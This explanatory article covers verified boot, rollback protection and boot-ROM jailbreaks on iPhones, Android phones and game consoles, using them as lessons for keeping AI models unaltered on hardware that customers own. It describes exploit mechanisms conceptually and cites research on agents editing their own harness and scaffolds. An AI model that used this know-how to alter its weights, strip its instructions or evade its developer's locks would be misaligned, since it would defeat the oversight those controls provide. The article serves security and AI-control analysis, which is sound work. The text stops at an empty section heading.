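# Verified boot, jailbreaking and rooting: what phones and game consoles show about freezing AI systems on hardware others hold

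## What a locked device is and what it would mean to freeze an AI on one

A locked device is a phone, game console or other computer that runs only software its maker has approved. iPhones, Xboxes and PlayStations work this way. Android phones do too, though some let the owner turn the lock off. Makers enforce the rule with cryptography that begins in the chip. Owners have been getting around it for more than two decades, some to play copied games and others to run Linux on a cheap computer.

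AI developers now face the same problem, because models already run on phones, in cars and on other hardware that customers own. A developer who wants such a model to keep behaving as it did in testing has to stop the customer from altering it. Phones and consoles provide a long, well-documented record of how such attempts tend to turn out.

### How a device tells approved software from the rest

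The lowest layer of software on a device is its firmware, the code that starts the machine and runs its hardware. The operating system sits above the firmware, and its core, the kernel, controls what every other program may do. Apps and games run on top of the operating system. Whoever controls a lower layer can usually control the ones above it, so the lock has to start at the lowest layer, as soon as the device powers on.

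Two mathematical tools make the lock possible. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. The second is the public-key signature, which NIST, the US standards agency, sets out in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. For example, Apple hashes a new version of its software, uses its private key to compute a signature from that hash, and sends the signature with the software. The phone hashes what it has received, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

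Only the private key can produce a signature that passes, and that key never leaves Apple. Reading the public key out of the phone doesn't help an owner forge a signature. But NIST warns that following the standard does not make any particular implementation secure, and in most breaks of phones and consoles, attackers have exploited the implementation rather than the mathematics.

In verified boot, or secure boot, each stage of a device's start-up checks the maker's signature on the next stage before running it. This sequence is called a chain of trust. On a phone or console it begins with the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, which no earlier program can check. The factory fixes this code at manufacture, and nobody can update it afterwards. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a boot ROM that contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the next program,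 which then verifies the kernel. Android's *Verified Boot* gives the aim as running code from a trusted source "rather than from an attacker or corruption". It also describes rollback protection, which stops a device from going back to old signed software with known flaws.

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to take control of a device. Jailbreaking means using an exploit to remove the maker's software restrictions from a locked phone or console. The word has a separate meaning for chatbots, where it refers to tricking them with a prompt. On Android the usual term is rooting, which means gaining full administrator rights. The name comes from "root", the administrator's account name on Linux-like systems.

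A tethered jailbreak works until the device restarts, and then the owner has to repeat it with the help of a computer. Without that help, the phone may get stuck halfway through starting, according to The iPhone Wiki's *Tethered jailbreak*. An untethered jailbreak survives restarts. A deeper flaw does not always make a jailbreak last longer. MIT's *Case Study* (2023), a set of course notes on iPhone security, discusses a jailbreak called checkra1n, which uses a flaw in the boot ROM itself. Apple can never repair that flaw on the phones that have it. Yet checkra1n is tethered, because it does not remove the signature check, and the owner has to run the exploit again at every start.

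### The owner as the attacker

Most computer security protects a device's owner from attackers somewhere else. A console maker has to secure the machine against its owner, who has taken it home and can open the case with a screwdriver. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) describes a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen on the security of the Xbox One, and compares securing the console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory.

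Chen's answer was to trust only the processor, because its 28-nanometre circuits are too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost. An owner can unplug any part outside the processor and connect something that imitates it. So the designers treated data from the flash storage, the hard drive and even the working memory as possibly forged, and they assumed that an attacker had a probe on every pin.

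The owner also has plenty of time. An intruder in a data centre may set off an alarm, but someone with a console at home can keep trying for years, replacing any units they ruin, without Microsoft finding out. Researchers call this the man-at-the-end problem, and they commonly assume that any defence in the owner's hands will eventually fail, so it can only delay the owner.

The same lock also protects the owner, which makes the subject awkward. MIT's staff say Apple has "security and business" reasons for signed start-up. The signature check stops criminals from distributing a doctored operating system and malware from installing itself permanently, but it also stops the owner from installing a system they choose. A related mechanism protects against thieves. Because a six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, a separate processor in the iPhone, itself under verified boot, limits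 the number of guesses. The maker and the owner both want to keep out thieves and malware, so the owner will gladly install the latest security update. An owner who wants to jailbreak the phone, however, has good reason to avoid that update.

The makers' motives are just as mixed. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* warns that jailbreaking removes protections against spyware and viruses, makes the phone unstable and breaches the software licence. The safety argument is real, but the MIT staff point out that the review process that keeps malicious apps out of Apple's store also enforces the rule that digital purchases go through Apple's own payment system.

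The financial motive for locking a device is easier to see with consoles. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005), who had helped to break that system, listed what Microsoft wanted to prevent on its first console with a single lock. Microsoft sold the hardware at a loss and earned the money back on games, so it lost money on a customer who bought an Xbox only to run Linux. Homebrew, meaning software that hobbyists write without a licence, threatened Microsoft's control over what the machine could do. Publishers of unlicensed commercial games would have paid no royalties, and copied games were piracy.

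That choice put people with quite different aims on the same side. *Freeing the Xbox* (2006), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the Xbox Linux developers' account. They had a working exploit in January 2003 and spent months looking for a way to open the console to Linux but not to copied games. They approached Microsoft and got no answer. In July they published it with code meant to block other uses, which they expected would only slow the pirates down. This is their own version of events, but a lock that shuts out harmless uses along with harmful ones gives skilled people with no interest in piracy a reason to attack it.

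Owners have other reasons as well. Many jailbreakers want features that Apple does not offer. Locks can also get in the way of repairs. An iPhone rejects a replacement Face ID module whose key does not match, which blocks a thief's rigged part but may also block an honest repairer's spare. Researchers want to see how the machines work. When a hacker finally broke the Xbox One's security, TechSpot said archivists could now study its firmware and help keep its games playable after the online services close.

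### What freezing an AI system would have to stop

Freezing an AI system means ensuring that a device runs only the model and surrounding software that the system's developer approved. The developer can still issue updates, as Apple does, but neither the owner nor anyone who takes over the device can make changes.

Freezing an AI most obviously means preventing changes to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who can edit them can retrain the model, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Verified boot suits this case well because the weights are stored as a file, and the file's hash changes if even one number does.

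Checking the approved weights doesn't stop the owner from running a different model, because the check will still pass if the approved file sits untouched in storage. To prevent the swap, the device has to refuse every model without a valid signature. It also has to refuse old signed models with known faults, which again requires rollback protection.

The software around the model is the hardest part to specify. A model that only answers questions needs little of it, but an agent, a system that takes actions on its own, needs a lot. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the model, its context (the instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

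Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, measured how much difference such changes can make when the weights stay fixed. They use "harness" to mean everything between the model and the world, including instructions, tools, memory and permission rules. They ran a fixed model on a set of tasks, grouped its failures by cause, and had the same model propose small edits to its own harness. They kept an edit only if it raised the score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered neither. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the success rate on a benchmark of command-line work rose from 15.1% to 36.0% on the tasks whose failures the model had studied, and from 23.8% to 38.1% on the rest. Scores rose in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, by up to 132% in relative terms.

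Those figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. The starting harness was deliberately bare, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the team used scores on the second set of tasks when choosing which edits to keep. Even so, a check on the weights would have found no change.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, draw the general conclusion for agents that write code. If an agent revises its work in rounds and the quality of the result can never exceed some ceiling B, the total gain cannot exceed B minus the starting quality, so the gains must shrink towards zero. They assume that a frozen model sets such a ceiling, and that rewriting the tools and tests around the model (the "scaffold", which others call the harness) can widen the range of results the agent can reach below it. For example, an agent might write itself a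 testing script and then attempt repairs that it previously had no way to check. On this view, frozen weights limit how good the agent's work can get but do not keep its behaviour steady along the way. This is still a hypothesis, because they have designed but not run the decisive experiment, which would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold.

Both works are about agents that improve themselves, and neither tests what happens when an owner deletes a safety instruction or adds a tool that the developer left out. But an owner with access to the same files could make such edits, and rewriting a page of instructions takes far less skill than retraining a model.

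A developer can sign the instructions and the tools. Memory is harder to sign because it is supposed to change with use, and nobody knows in advance what an assistant will learn about its user. Consoles also hold both fixed software and data that changes. According to 3mdeb, the Xbox One keeps its system software in a read-only area, which it checks, separate from the areas that games and users can write to. Steil recounts that the first Xbox's signature checks covered games but not the saved games they loaded, and hackers got in through a modified save file.

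### Three standards of success

Whether a lock has worked depends on what its maker needed from it. The strictest standard is that nobody ever modifies a single device. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, conceded that hackers had opened every earlier console to piracy, and presented the Xbox One, then almost six years old, as a break with that history. It held out until 2026, when a hacker named Gaasedelen got past its boot ROM with two precisely timed dips in the processor's voltage, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*. The Xbox One therefore failed the strictest standard after more than a decade, when Microsoft had largely moved on to newer consoles.

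Microsoft had a more modest goal, which was to keep most owners from modifying their devices. According to 3mdeb, the company wanted a break to cost more than ten games, or about $600, because a pirate will not spend more on a break than it saves them on games. The figure does not carry over to AI, because what someone might gain from an altered model has no such natural limit. Copying is also a problem, because a lock controls only the device it is in. Once one person has extracted the weights from one device, anybody can run them on hardware that has no lock.

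The modest goal also depends on each device having to be broken separately. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, uses door locks to explain what happens otherwise. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start afresh at the next door. An attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make one key card that opens every room, and can publish the method for people with no skill to use. This is a class break, in which a single flaw or leaked secret opens every device of a model. The first break may take a specialist months in a laboratory, but later ones may require only a download. A voltage attack on an opened console, by contrast, requires some labour from each owner, at least until somebody sells a chip that automates it.

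The remaining standard is to detect modified devices and refuse them service, on the assumption that some owners will succeed in modifying theirs. Apple reserves the right to refuse service to any iPhone with unauthorised software, and warns that iMessage, FaceTime and Apple Pay may stop working on a jailbroken one. The more rigorous version is remote attestation, in which the device's hardware sends a server a signed report of the software it is running. Refusal hurts only an owner who needs the service. Losing payments on a jailbroken phone is a nuisance, but an AI model that runs entirely on the device will keep working with the network switched off.

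## How a device checks its software at start-up and refuses old versions

The developer of a model that runs offline on a phone depends on the checks the phone runs on its own each time it starts. Apple and Google have published much of how their checks work, and outside researchers have documented much of the rest.

### How an iPhone starts

When an iPhone powers on, its main processor runs the boot ROM. This program is about 150 kilobytes in the A12 chip of 2018, according to Levin's *OS*, a book chapter on Apple's start-up code. The boot ROM uses Apple's root key to verify iBoot, which then verifies the kernel. iBoot also switches on several hardware protections that the kernel later relies on, so the pseudonymous researcher amarioguy (2025) warns in *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser* that an attacker who controls iBoot can bypass those protections too.

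According to Apple, other processors in the phone also verify their own software, including the cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, which limits PIN guesses.

If a check fails, the phone stops and waits for the owner to connect it to a computer and restore it. If the boot ROM can't load iBoot, it switches to a basic USB mode and accepts a replacement only if that has a valid signature. Without this mode, a damaged iBoot would make the phone useless. But the mode also requires the boot ROM, which nobody can update, to handle whatever data arrives over the cable, and attackers eventually found a flaw in that code.

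Since the iPhone 5S of 2013, Apple has wrapped the programs in this chain in a file format called Image4. Each program, called the payload, comes with a manifest that lists the hashes of all the programs used in start-up and facts about the phone they are meant for. Apple signs only the manifest. The phone accepts a program if its hash matches the one in the manifest, and never accepts a program that arrives without a manifest.

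Before iBoot loads the kernel, it hashes the manifest and compares the result with the hash of the manifest that the previous stage accepted. If they match, iBoot skips the signature check, which the previous stage has already done, and the phone starts slightly faster. An attacker who could change the stored hash could bypass the signature check, so the boot ROM puts the hash in hardware registers and locks them. If the hashes differ, iBoot checks the manifest's signature and the certificates that link it to Apple's root key. In both cases, iBoot then confirms that the manifest was made for this phone and that the kernel's hash matches the one in the manifest.

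According to amarioguy, the programs on phones sold to the public generally have to share one manifest, so an owner can't combine a new kernel with an older iBoot, even though Apple signed both. A developer who wants to freeze an AI agent would need a similar rule, because approved weights and an approved but older set of tools may never have been tested together.

Because the first check is fixed in the boot ROM, Apple cannot give it a new signature algorithm on phones it has already sold. In Apple's 2025 software, amarioguy found code for checking ML-DSA-87 signatures, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Some versions of the check also require a signature of the older RSA type. There was no sign yet that any iPhone used the code at start-up, and a phone whose boot ROM lacks the code could not use it for the first check.

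### Apple's permission for each installation

Most signed software will install on any device of the right model for as long as the device trusts the key, but an iPhone needs new permission for each installation. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the exchange. The phone sends Apple's server the hashes of the programs it is about to install, its chip's unique identity number (the ECID) and a nonce, which is a random number used once. The server compares the hashes with a list of the versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, the server adds the ECID, signs the result and sends it back to the phone as a signed manifest.

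The ECID stops an owner from copying the approval to a second phone. The nonce stops an owner from reusing a saved approval after Apple has withdrawn that version, because the phone will have generated a different number by then. Until Apple added the nonce in 2011, owners archived the server's replies for old versions and played them back to their phones.

Apple can withdraw a version by taking it off the server's list, without changing anything on users' phones. In October 2025, amarioguy noted that Apple had stopped authorising iOS 18 for devices able to run iOS 26, so attempts to install it would fail. Apple had approved the same files a few weeks before.

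The server controls only what an owner can install, because an iPhone does not contact Apple every time it starts. At an ordinary start, the phone reads the nonce from a copy stored with the software, and that copy always matches the manifest. A phone that already has iOS 18 can therefore keep running it.

Nobody can install any version, even the newest, without a connection to Apple's server, either. If Apple turned the server off, nobody could restore a damaged iPhone. Apple is unlikely to do that, but an AI start-up that copied the scheme would have to keep its own server running for as long as customers kept their devices.

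### Android's signed list and hash tree

Many companies make Android phones, so Google publishes a common design for them to build into their start-up software. Google's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes the central part of this design, a small signed structure called vbmeta. It holds the information needed to check the partitions, or sections, of the phone's storage. The bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, verifies the signature on vbmeta with a key it already trusts, and can then rely on the hashes inside.

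The phone reads small partitions, such as the one that holds the kernel, only once, so the bootloader loads the whole partition into memory, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in vbmeta. If the hashes differ, Android doesn't start.

The rest of the operating system may take up several gigabytes. Hashing it all at every start would be slow and use a lot of power, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*. Android instead uses a hash tree, which lets a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity check each piece of data as the phone reads it.

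To build the tree, the phone maker cuts the partition into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and hashes each one with SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. One block has room for 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 of these hashes. The maker packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until only one block is left. The hash of that block is the root hash, which the maker stores in vbmeta.

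A partition of 4 GiB works out as follows:

| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system data | 1,048,576 | 4 GiB |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 8,192 | 32 MiB |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 64 | 256 KiB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KiB |

The top block contains only 64 hashes, and zeros fill the rest of it. All the hashes together take up a little over 32 MiB, less than 1% of the partition.

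Suppose an attacker changes one byte of the operating system. The hash of the data block containing that byte changes. That hash is stored in a block one level up, so that block's hash changes too, and so on up to the root. The attacker can recalculate all these hashes and write them to storage. But the new root hash won't match the one in vbmeta, and the attacker can't sign a new vbmeta without the maker's private key.

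To check a block, the kernel hashes it and the blocks on a single path up the tree. In this example, that means hashing four blocks of 4 KiB rather than the whole 4 GiB, and even fewer once the upper levels are in memory. A hash tree would also work for the weights of an AI model, which are a large file that stays the same between updates. It would save less time, though, because many models use all of their weights to produce each word, so the phone would end up checking the whole file anyway.

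Designers can cut the work further by checking each block only the first time the device reads it. *dm-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that this setting detects changes made while the device was off but not those made while it is running. This is a serious weakness if the device's owner may have wired something to the storage chip.

Google introduced these checks gradually. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that Android 4.4 warned the user about altered software but started anyway. Android 7.0 refused to start, and Android 8.0 introduced the current design with rollback protection. Strict checking cannot distinguish a worn-out memory cell from an attack, so Android 7.0 also added error correction, which can repair limited damage. The kernel checks the repaired data against the tree.

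The phone maker can also delegate a partition to another company by listing that company's public key in vbmeta. The phone then accepts whatever the company signs for that partition, and the phone maker can withdraw this permission by issuing a new vbmeta. An AI developer whose model comes installed on another company's phones could use this to update the model without asking the phone maker to sign each version, though the developer would still rely on the phone maker's bootloader to enforce the check.

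### What consoles add

A signature stops people from altering software but not from reading it, and reading the code is a good way to find flaws, so makers also encrypt some of their firmware. Levin explains that on iPhones, Apple encrypts iBoot with a key held in a dedicated unit inside the chip, which decrypts data without letting software read the key. But someone who takes control early enough in the start-up can make the unit decrypt whatever they like. Keys that unlock individual copies of iBoot appeared online for all versions of iOS 12, though nobody outside knows for certain how people got them. In 2018 somebody also leaked iBoot's source code.

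Console makers expect the owner to attack, and they have gone further. Microsoft's Xbox 360, released in 2005, had a different secret key in each console's processor. It also encrypted part of its working memory, so that an owner who attached a probe to the wires would pick up scrambled data. Separate keys limit the damage from a successful attack, because an owner who extracts one can decrypt the data on that console only. If every console shared a key, extracting it from one would expose the data on all of them.

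Later consoles, including the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4, also have a small, separate security processor that holds keys and decrypts software. A hacker who takes over the main processor through a faulty game still can't read the keys directly.

Encryption may matter more to an AI developer than to a phone maker. A device owner who copies a model's weights has the product itself, while one who copies Android's system files gains little because Google publishes most of the code. But the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the chip has to protect them in memory while the model is running.

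### Refusing old versions

Of the checks described so far, only Apple's server would reject an old version that the maker signed and later found to be faulty. The Android Open Source Project describes an attacker who gains control of the kernel through a flaw but would lose it when the phone restarts. Before restarting the phone, the attacker installs an older version of Android with worse flaws. The phone starts the old version because its signature is valid, and the attacker uses one of its flaws to make their control permanent and turn off updates. An owner who wants to root the phone has the same reason to go back to an old version, and can often install it openly.

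Android blocks old versions with a number called the rollback index. The maker puts one in each set of signed verification data (vbmeta) and raises it after fixing security flaws. The phone stores the highest index it has accepted and refuses software with a lower one. Different parts of the system can have their own indexes, so rollback_index[n] must be at least stored_rollback_index[n] for every part n.

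Many phones keep two copies of the system so they can fall back on the old one if an update fails. In an example from Google, copy A has the indexes 42 and 101, and the newer copy B has 43 and 103. If the stored values are 42 and 101, either copy can start. Once B has started successfully, the phone raises the stored values to 43 and 103, and from then on it refuses A. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* explains that if the phone raised the values first and B then failed to start, it would have no usable version left.

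The stored index doesn't work as a safeguard if an owner can reset it, so phones don't keep it in ordinary storage. CopperheadOS's *Verified boot / remote attestation*, the documentation of a security-focused version of Android, describes how Google's Pixel 2 used a replay-protected memory block. This is a small area of storage that accepts a new value only with proof that the sender knows a secret key. It also uses a counter to reject old messages that someone has recorded and sent again.

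Consoles have long used fuses for the same purpose, tiny links inside the processor that software can permanently blow. On the Nintendo Switch, each version of the start-up software includes the number of fuses that should already have blown. If fewer have blown, the software blows the missing ones. If more have blown, the software must be out of date, and the console refuses to start. An owner can't return to an old version by restoring a saved copy of the console's storage, because the fuses are in the processor. Nintendo doesn't blow a fuse with every update, because the chip has a limited number.

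Fuses and stored indexes work offline and stop old software from starting as well as from being installed. But they block a version only after the device has received a newer one. Apple can withdraw a version on its server within hours, but phones already running that version can keep running it. None of these methods can stop a device from running its current version if its owner keeps it offline and never updates it.

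### Why makers hesitate to raise the number

In January 2026, a OnePlus update blew a fuse on the company's 13, 13T and 15 phones to enforce rollback protection, 9to5Google reported. If owners then installed older software, their phones could stop working, and the repair tools they had relied on would no longer revive the phones.

OnePlus had long been popular with people who like to modify their phones. Android Authority's *I’ve been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026) points out that owners used to go back to the previous version when an update drained the battery or broke a feature. The columnist suspected that the company mainly wanted to stop resellers from putting international software on cheaper Chinese phones, but offered no direct evidence. Google's Pixel phones also block old versions, but Google gives owners a public tool and instructions for reinstalling the software.

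OnePlus said it had blocked downgrades temporarily for security reasons and promised to allow them again in its next routine update, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). Nobody can repair a blown fuse, so if the reports about fuses were right, the company would presumably have to reissue the older software with a higher version number.

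Phone makers were weighing similar trade-offs years earlier. *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (2017) showed that attackers could load old signed software into the protected part of Android phones, and it lists the makers' reasons for not simply raising version numbers. They said that fixing phones already on the market would take too much work, and that an attacker would need other flaws too, which they could fix instead. They also argued that the weakness could be considered a feature, since some users want to downgrade parts of their system. CopperheadOS adds that makers like to test old releases on the same devices, which they can't do once the fuses have blown.

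*Spill the TeA*, a 2024 study by Busch, Mao and Payer, examined trusted apps on Android phones. These small signed programs handle fingerprints, payments and copy protection in a protected part of the processor called the trusted execution environment. Where the phone supports it, each app has its own version counter. The team collected 35,541 copies of these apps from 1,330 firmware releases for 51 phone models from five of the largest Android manufacturers, and checked them against 37 publicly known flaws. They found only 190 counter increases, all on Samsung phones. On 29 of the 51 models, the latest firmware would still accept at least one old app with a known flaw.

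They reached that figure mostly by analysing firmware files, but they also tried to load 29 old apps on four fully updated phones, and 28 loaded. One phone refused the other app because Samsung had raised its counter. Xiaomi had removed a flawed app from a phone's firmware in 2022, but the phone would still accept the old signed copy. An AI developer who withdrew a faulty model would face the same problem, because deleting it from the download page would not affect the signed copies people had kept.

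Trusted apps are a special case because they load and unload while the phone is running, and the study does not show that makers neglect the operating system's own index to the same extent. Some makers have also improved. Samsung regularly raised the counters on its newest phones in the study, and Google, starting with the Pixel 6, stopped phones from loading trusted apps separately and shipped them in the signed firmware. Still, CCC's *Not To Be Trusted*, the abstract of a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, called missing rollback protection for trusted apps a widespread issue.

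Busch and colleagues also found that raising a counter can tip off attackers. Samsung fixed a critical flaw in a copy-protection app and raised the app's counter on the Galaxy A10, but not on the S10, A40 or S20, whose versions of the app shared the same code. Anyone comparing the firmware could guess that the old app had a serious flaw and then try to exploit it on the other phones. If a maker raises the counters on all its models on a fixed schedule, an increase no longer suggests a serious flaw. Google also advises phone makers to raise the operating system's rollback index regularly. If a maker never sets the index, it stays at zero, and every old version passes the rollback check.

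### A lock that needs constant updates

A valid signature proves who made a piece of software, but not that the software is free of flaws. Google describes verified boot as checking that code is authentic and "doesn't have any known security flaws". Because this covers only known flaws, a version that passes today may have a flaw that somebody discovers next month. Devices will keep accepting that version until the maker has fixed the flaw, delivered the fix and blocked the old software.

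Those steps take time, and some makers can't complete them on every device. Among the trusted apps with published flaws, Busch and colleagues found only 22 that a counter increase had blocked, on average 99 days after the flaw became public. Samsung told the team that it could not bring the fix to certain older phones because the fix depended on a very large update to the company's internal infrastructure.

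A maker can't rely on owners to install a fix, because rollback protection blocks older software but doesn't force updates. Console makers have some leverage, since new games and online play often require recent firmware. The developer of a model that runs offline has much less, unless the next model is good enough that owners want it.

Freezing an AI system by shipping it once and never changing it would therefore leave its security flaws unfixed and give attackers unlimited time to find them. To keep the system locked, the developer has to go on updating the software around the model, and sometimes the model itself. That requires a signing key that stays in use for as long as the devices do. Anyone who holds the key, including someone who has stolen it, can change every copy of the model.

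## Flaws in the permanent start-up code

Updates can repair almost every program on a phone or console, but they can't change the boot ROM. If that code has a flaw that lets an owner take control, every device with the chip will have the flaw for as long as the device works. Later checks don't help, because an attacker who controls the boot ROM can make it start an unsigned bootloader, which can load an altered kernel, and so on up to an altered AI model. Rollback protection also fails. When an exploit called checkm8 appeared in 2019, jailbreakers expected it to let them install old versions of iOS without Apple's approval, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak*.

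The factory puts the same code into every chip of a given design, so a boot ROM flaw is usually a class break. These are four of the best-known exploits:

| Exploit | Public since | Chips | Devices include |
|---|---|---|---|
| limera1n | 2010 | Apple A4 and earlier | iPhone 3GS and 4, first iPad |
| Fusée Gelée | April 2018 | Nvidia Tegra X1 and earlier | Nintendo Switch, Nvidia Shield TV |
| checkm8 | September 2019 | Apple A5 to A11 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X |
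| usbliter8 | June 2026 | Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5 | iPhone XS, XR and 11, Apple Watch Series 4 and 5 |

All four work over a USB cable and require no changes to the chip. The Xbox One's boot ROM was not broken until someone disturbed the processor's voltage, an attack TechSpot described as far harder than the one on iPhones.

### Why the recovery mode is the way in

A boot ROM is a small program that does little, so it gives an attacker few places to start. The main exception is the USB recovery mode, which iPhones and many other devices use to replace damaged software. The mode runs only signed software, but a device can't check a file's signature until it has received the file, and it has to respond to routine USB requests before the transfer can begin. Some boot ROM code therefore has to handle data from an unknown computer before any check.

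*Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) describes a flaw in the boot ROM of the Nintendo Switch's Tegra X1 processor. A computer can ask any USB device for its status, and the request includes the maximum reply length the computer will accept. The correct reply is two bytes long. For some of these requests, Nvidia's code used the computer's maximum as the length of the reply and copied up to 65,535 bytes into a much smaller area of memory.

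The extra bytes overwrote data on the stack, where the processor stores which instruction to return to after finishing a task. The attacker could also choose those bytes, because the recovery mode loads a whole command and its attached program into memory, right next to the stack, before checking the signature. The faulty copy put the attacker's data on the stack, and the processor then jumped to the attacker's program without ever running the signature check.

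Most modern software has defences against this kind of mistake. Programs can place marker values on the stack to detect overwriting, and processors can block code from running in memory meant for data. The Tegra boot ROM used neither defence, apparently to save space and keep the code simple.

Fusée Gelée also gave the attacker access to the console's secret keys. A Tegra chip normally blocks access to the keys in its fuses before it starts the next program, but the attack took control before that happened. A second group of hackers, fail0verflow, published its own version of the attack in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, and reported that an owner could extract all the cryptographic keys and the boot ROM. The group used the flaw, which affected every Switch then in existence, to run Linux on the console.

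Nvidia and Nintendo could not have kept this flaw quiet for long. fail0verflow called it "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it", and Temkin's group believed a third team was preparing to sell an equivalent exploit. fail0verflow had given Google, whose Android devices often use Tegra chips, 90 days' notice before publication. Somebody leaked the bug two days before the deadline.

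The flaw also had uses unrelated to games. Lu (2022), in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, used it to repair a dead Nvidia television box. Otherwise, only Nvidia's factories could have repaired the box, because only Nvidia had the signing key.

Nvidia's next chip, the Tegra X2, did not seem to have the same mistake, but its recovery mode had another. In a December 2025 talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze reported an unpatchable flaw in every X2. The chip is in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers, which run the cars' driver-assistance software. Katze had started with another X2 device, the Magic Leap One headset, after its maker shut down the activation servers that the headsets needed.

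### Three rounds with Apple

In 2010 the hacker George Hotz released limera1n, which corrupted the boot ROM's memory over USB and let owners load unsigned system software. It worked so smoothly that owners could install altered firmware with Apple's own iTunes, according to *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) by Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones. Limera1n could also be used to extract data. In 2013 a security firm used it to get users' data by trying one passcode after another, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). Apple later moved the keys to users' data into the Secure Enclave, which limits passcode guesses even when an attacker controls the main processor.

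Nine years passed before anybody published another boot ROM exploit for iPhones. The pseudonymous researcher axi0mX then released checkm8, which MacRumors estimated affected hundreds of millions of devices. It exploited a bug in the code that handled USB connections. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, a US centre that tracks software flaws, classed the bug as a use-after-free, in which a program gives back an area of memory but later uses it again by mistake. If an attacker has filled that area in the meantime, the program treats the attacker's data as its own.

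The boot ROM is read-only, so an attacker can't delete the signature check from it. Elcomsoft describes how an attacker can instead copy part of the boot ROM into working memory, disable the check in the copy, and make the processor use the copy. A restart wipes the working memory, which is why checkra1n, the jailbreak built on checkm8, is tethered.

The third exploit, usbliter8, came from Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona company that sells spyware and hacking tools to government agencies, according to TechCrunch's *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (2026). The company's own account, *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), traces the exploit to two separate mistakes. One is in the USB controller, hardware that Apple buys from the chip designer Synopsys. The controller writes incoming packets straight into memory and moves its writing position forward by the size of each packet. After three packets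 it moves back 24 bytes, the size of three standard 8-byte packets. But it also accepts shorter packets. If three packets take up only 12 bytes, the controller still moves back 24 and ends up 12 bytes before the start of its buffer. An attacker can repeat this to reach memory that the controller should never access.

The attack also depended on a mistake by Apple. The A12 and A13 have a hardware unit that can confine the USB controller to its own area of memory, but the boot ROM leaves this unit set to let everything through. The A14 and later chips appear to set it correctly, which makes the controller's error harmless. The older A11 is safe because its software resets the writing position after every packet.

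The A13 also has pointer authentication, which adds a cryptographic tag to the addresses on the stack so that the processor can detect a forged one. This blocked the simple method that worked on the A12, so Paradigm Shift had to corrupt several other parts of memory in stages to get the same control. That presumably took a lot of extra work, which later attackers don't have to repeat.

### What the exploits don't give

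None of these exploits works over the internet, because the attacker has to have the device in hand, put it into recovery mode and connect a cable. Usbliter8 also requires a small programmable circuit board, since an ordinary computer can't send the malformed packets. These requirements are obstacles for a thief or a spy, but much less so for the device's owner.

The project description for usbliter8, reproduced in CodeKK's *usbliter8*, calls the exploit tethered, meaning that it must be repeated at every start, although TechSpot reported that firmware altered with it survives a restart. Altered files may well stay in storage, but at an ordinary start the boot ROM will check signatures again and refuse an unsigned bootloader. An owner who wants a phone to run an altered AI model all the time would therefore have to connect the board after every restart, while someone who only wants to copy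 the model's weights needs the exploit to work once.

A tethered exploit can also be hard to detect, because it does not have to change anything in storage. fail0verflow said that existing Switch software could not detect that an owner had started Linux from a separate memory card. Trail of Bits said that nobody could tell whether someone had used checkm8 on an iPhone, except from the side effects of what they did next.

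The Secure Enclave has held up better. Paradigm Shift did not break it, though the company warned that control of the main processor opens new ways to attack it. Apple had planned for an attacker gaining that control. According to Trail of Bits, switching an iPhone into the debugging mode that checkm8 makes available forces the Enclave to change one of its keys, which makes the user's data impossible to decrypt.

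An experiment from August 2026 shows how much a modern iPhone depends on the Enclave. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Successfully Booted Jailbroken Version of iOS 27* reports that researchers used usbliter8 to start an altered test version of iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro. The phone ran unsigned code, but passcodes, Wi-Fi and the cellular connection could stop working, and installing the altered system could erase the phone. The researchers advised people not to try it on their main phone. Better tools may fix some of these problems. Even without fixes, losing Wi-Fi and the cellular connection would not stop a model that runs offline.

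### Who used them

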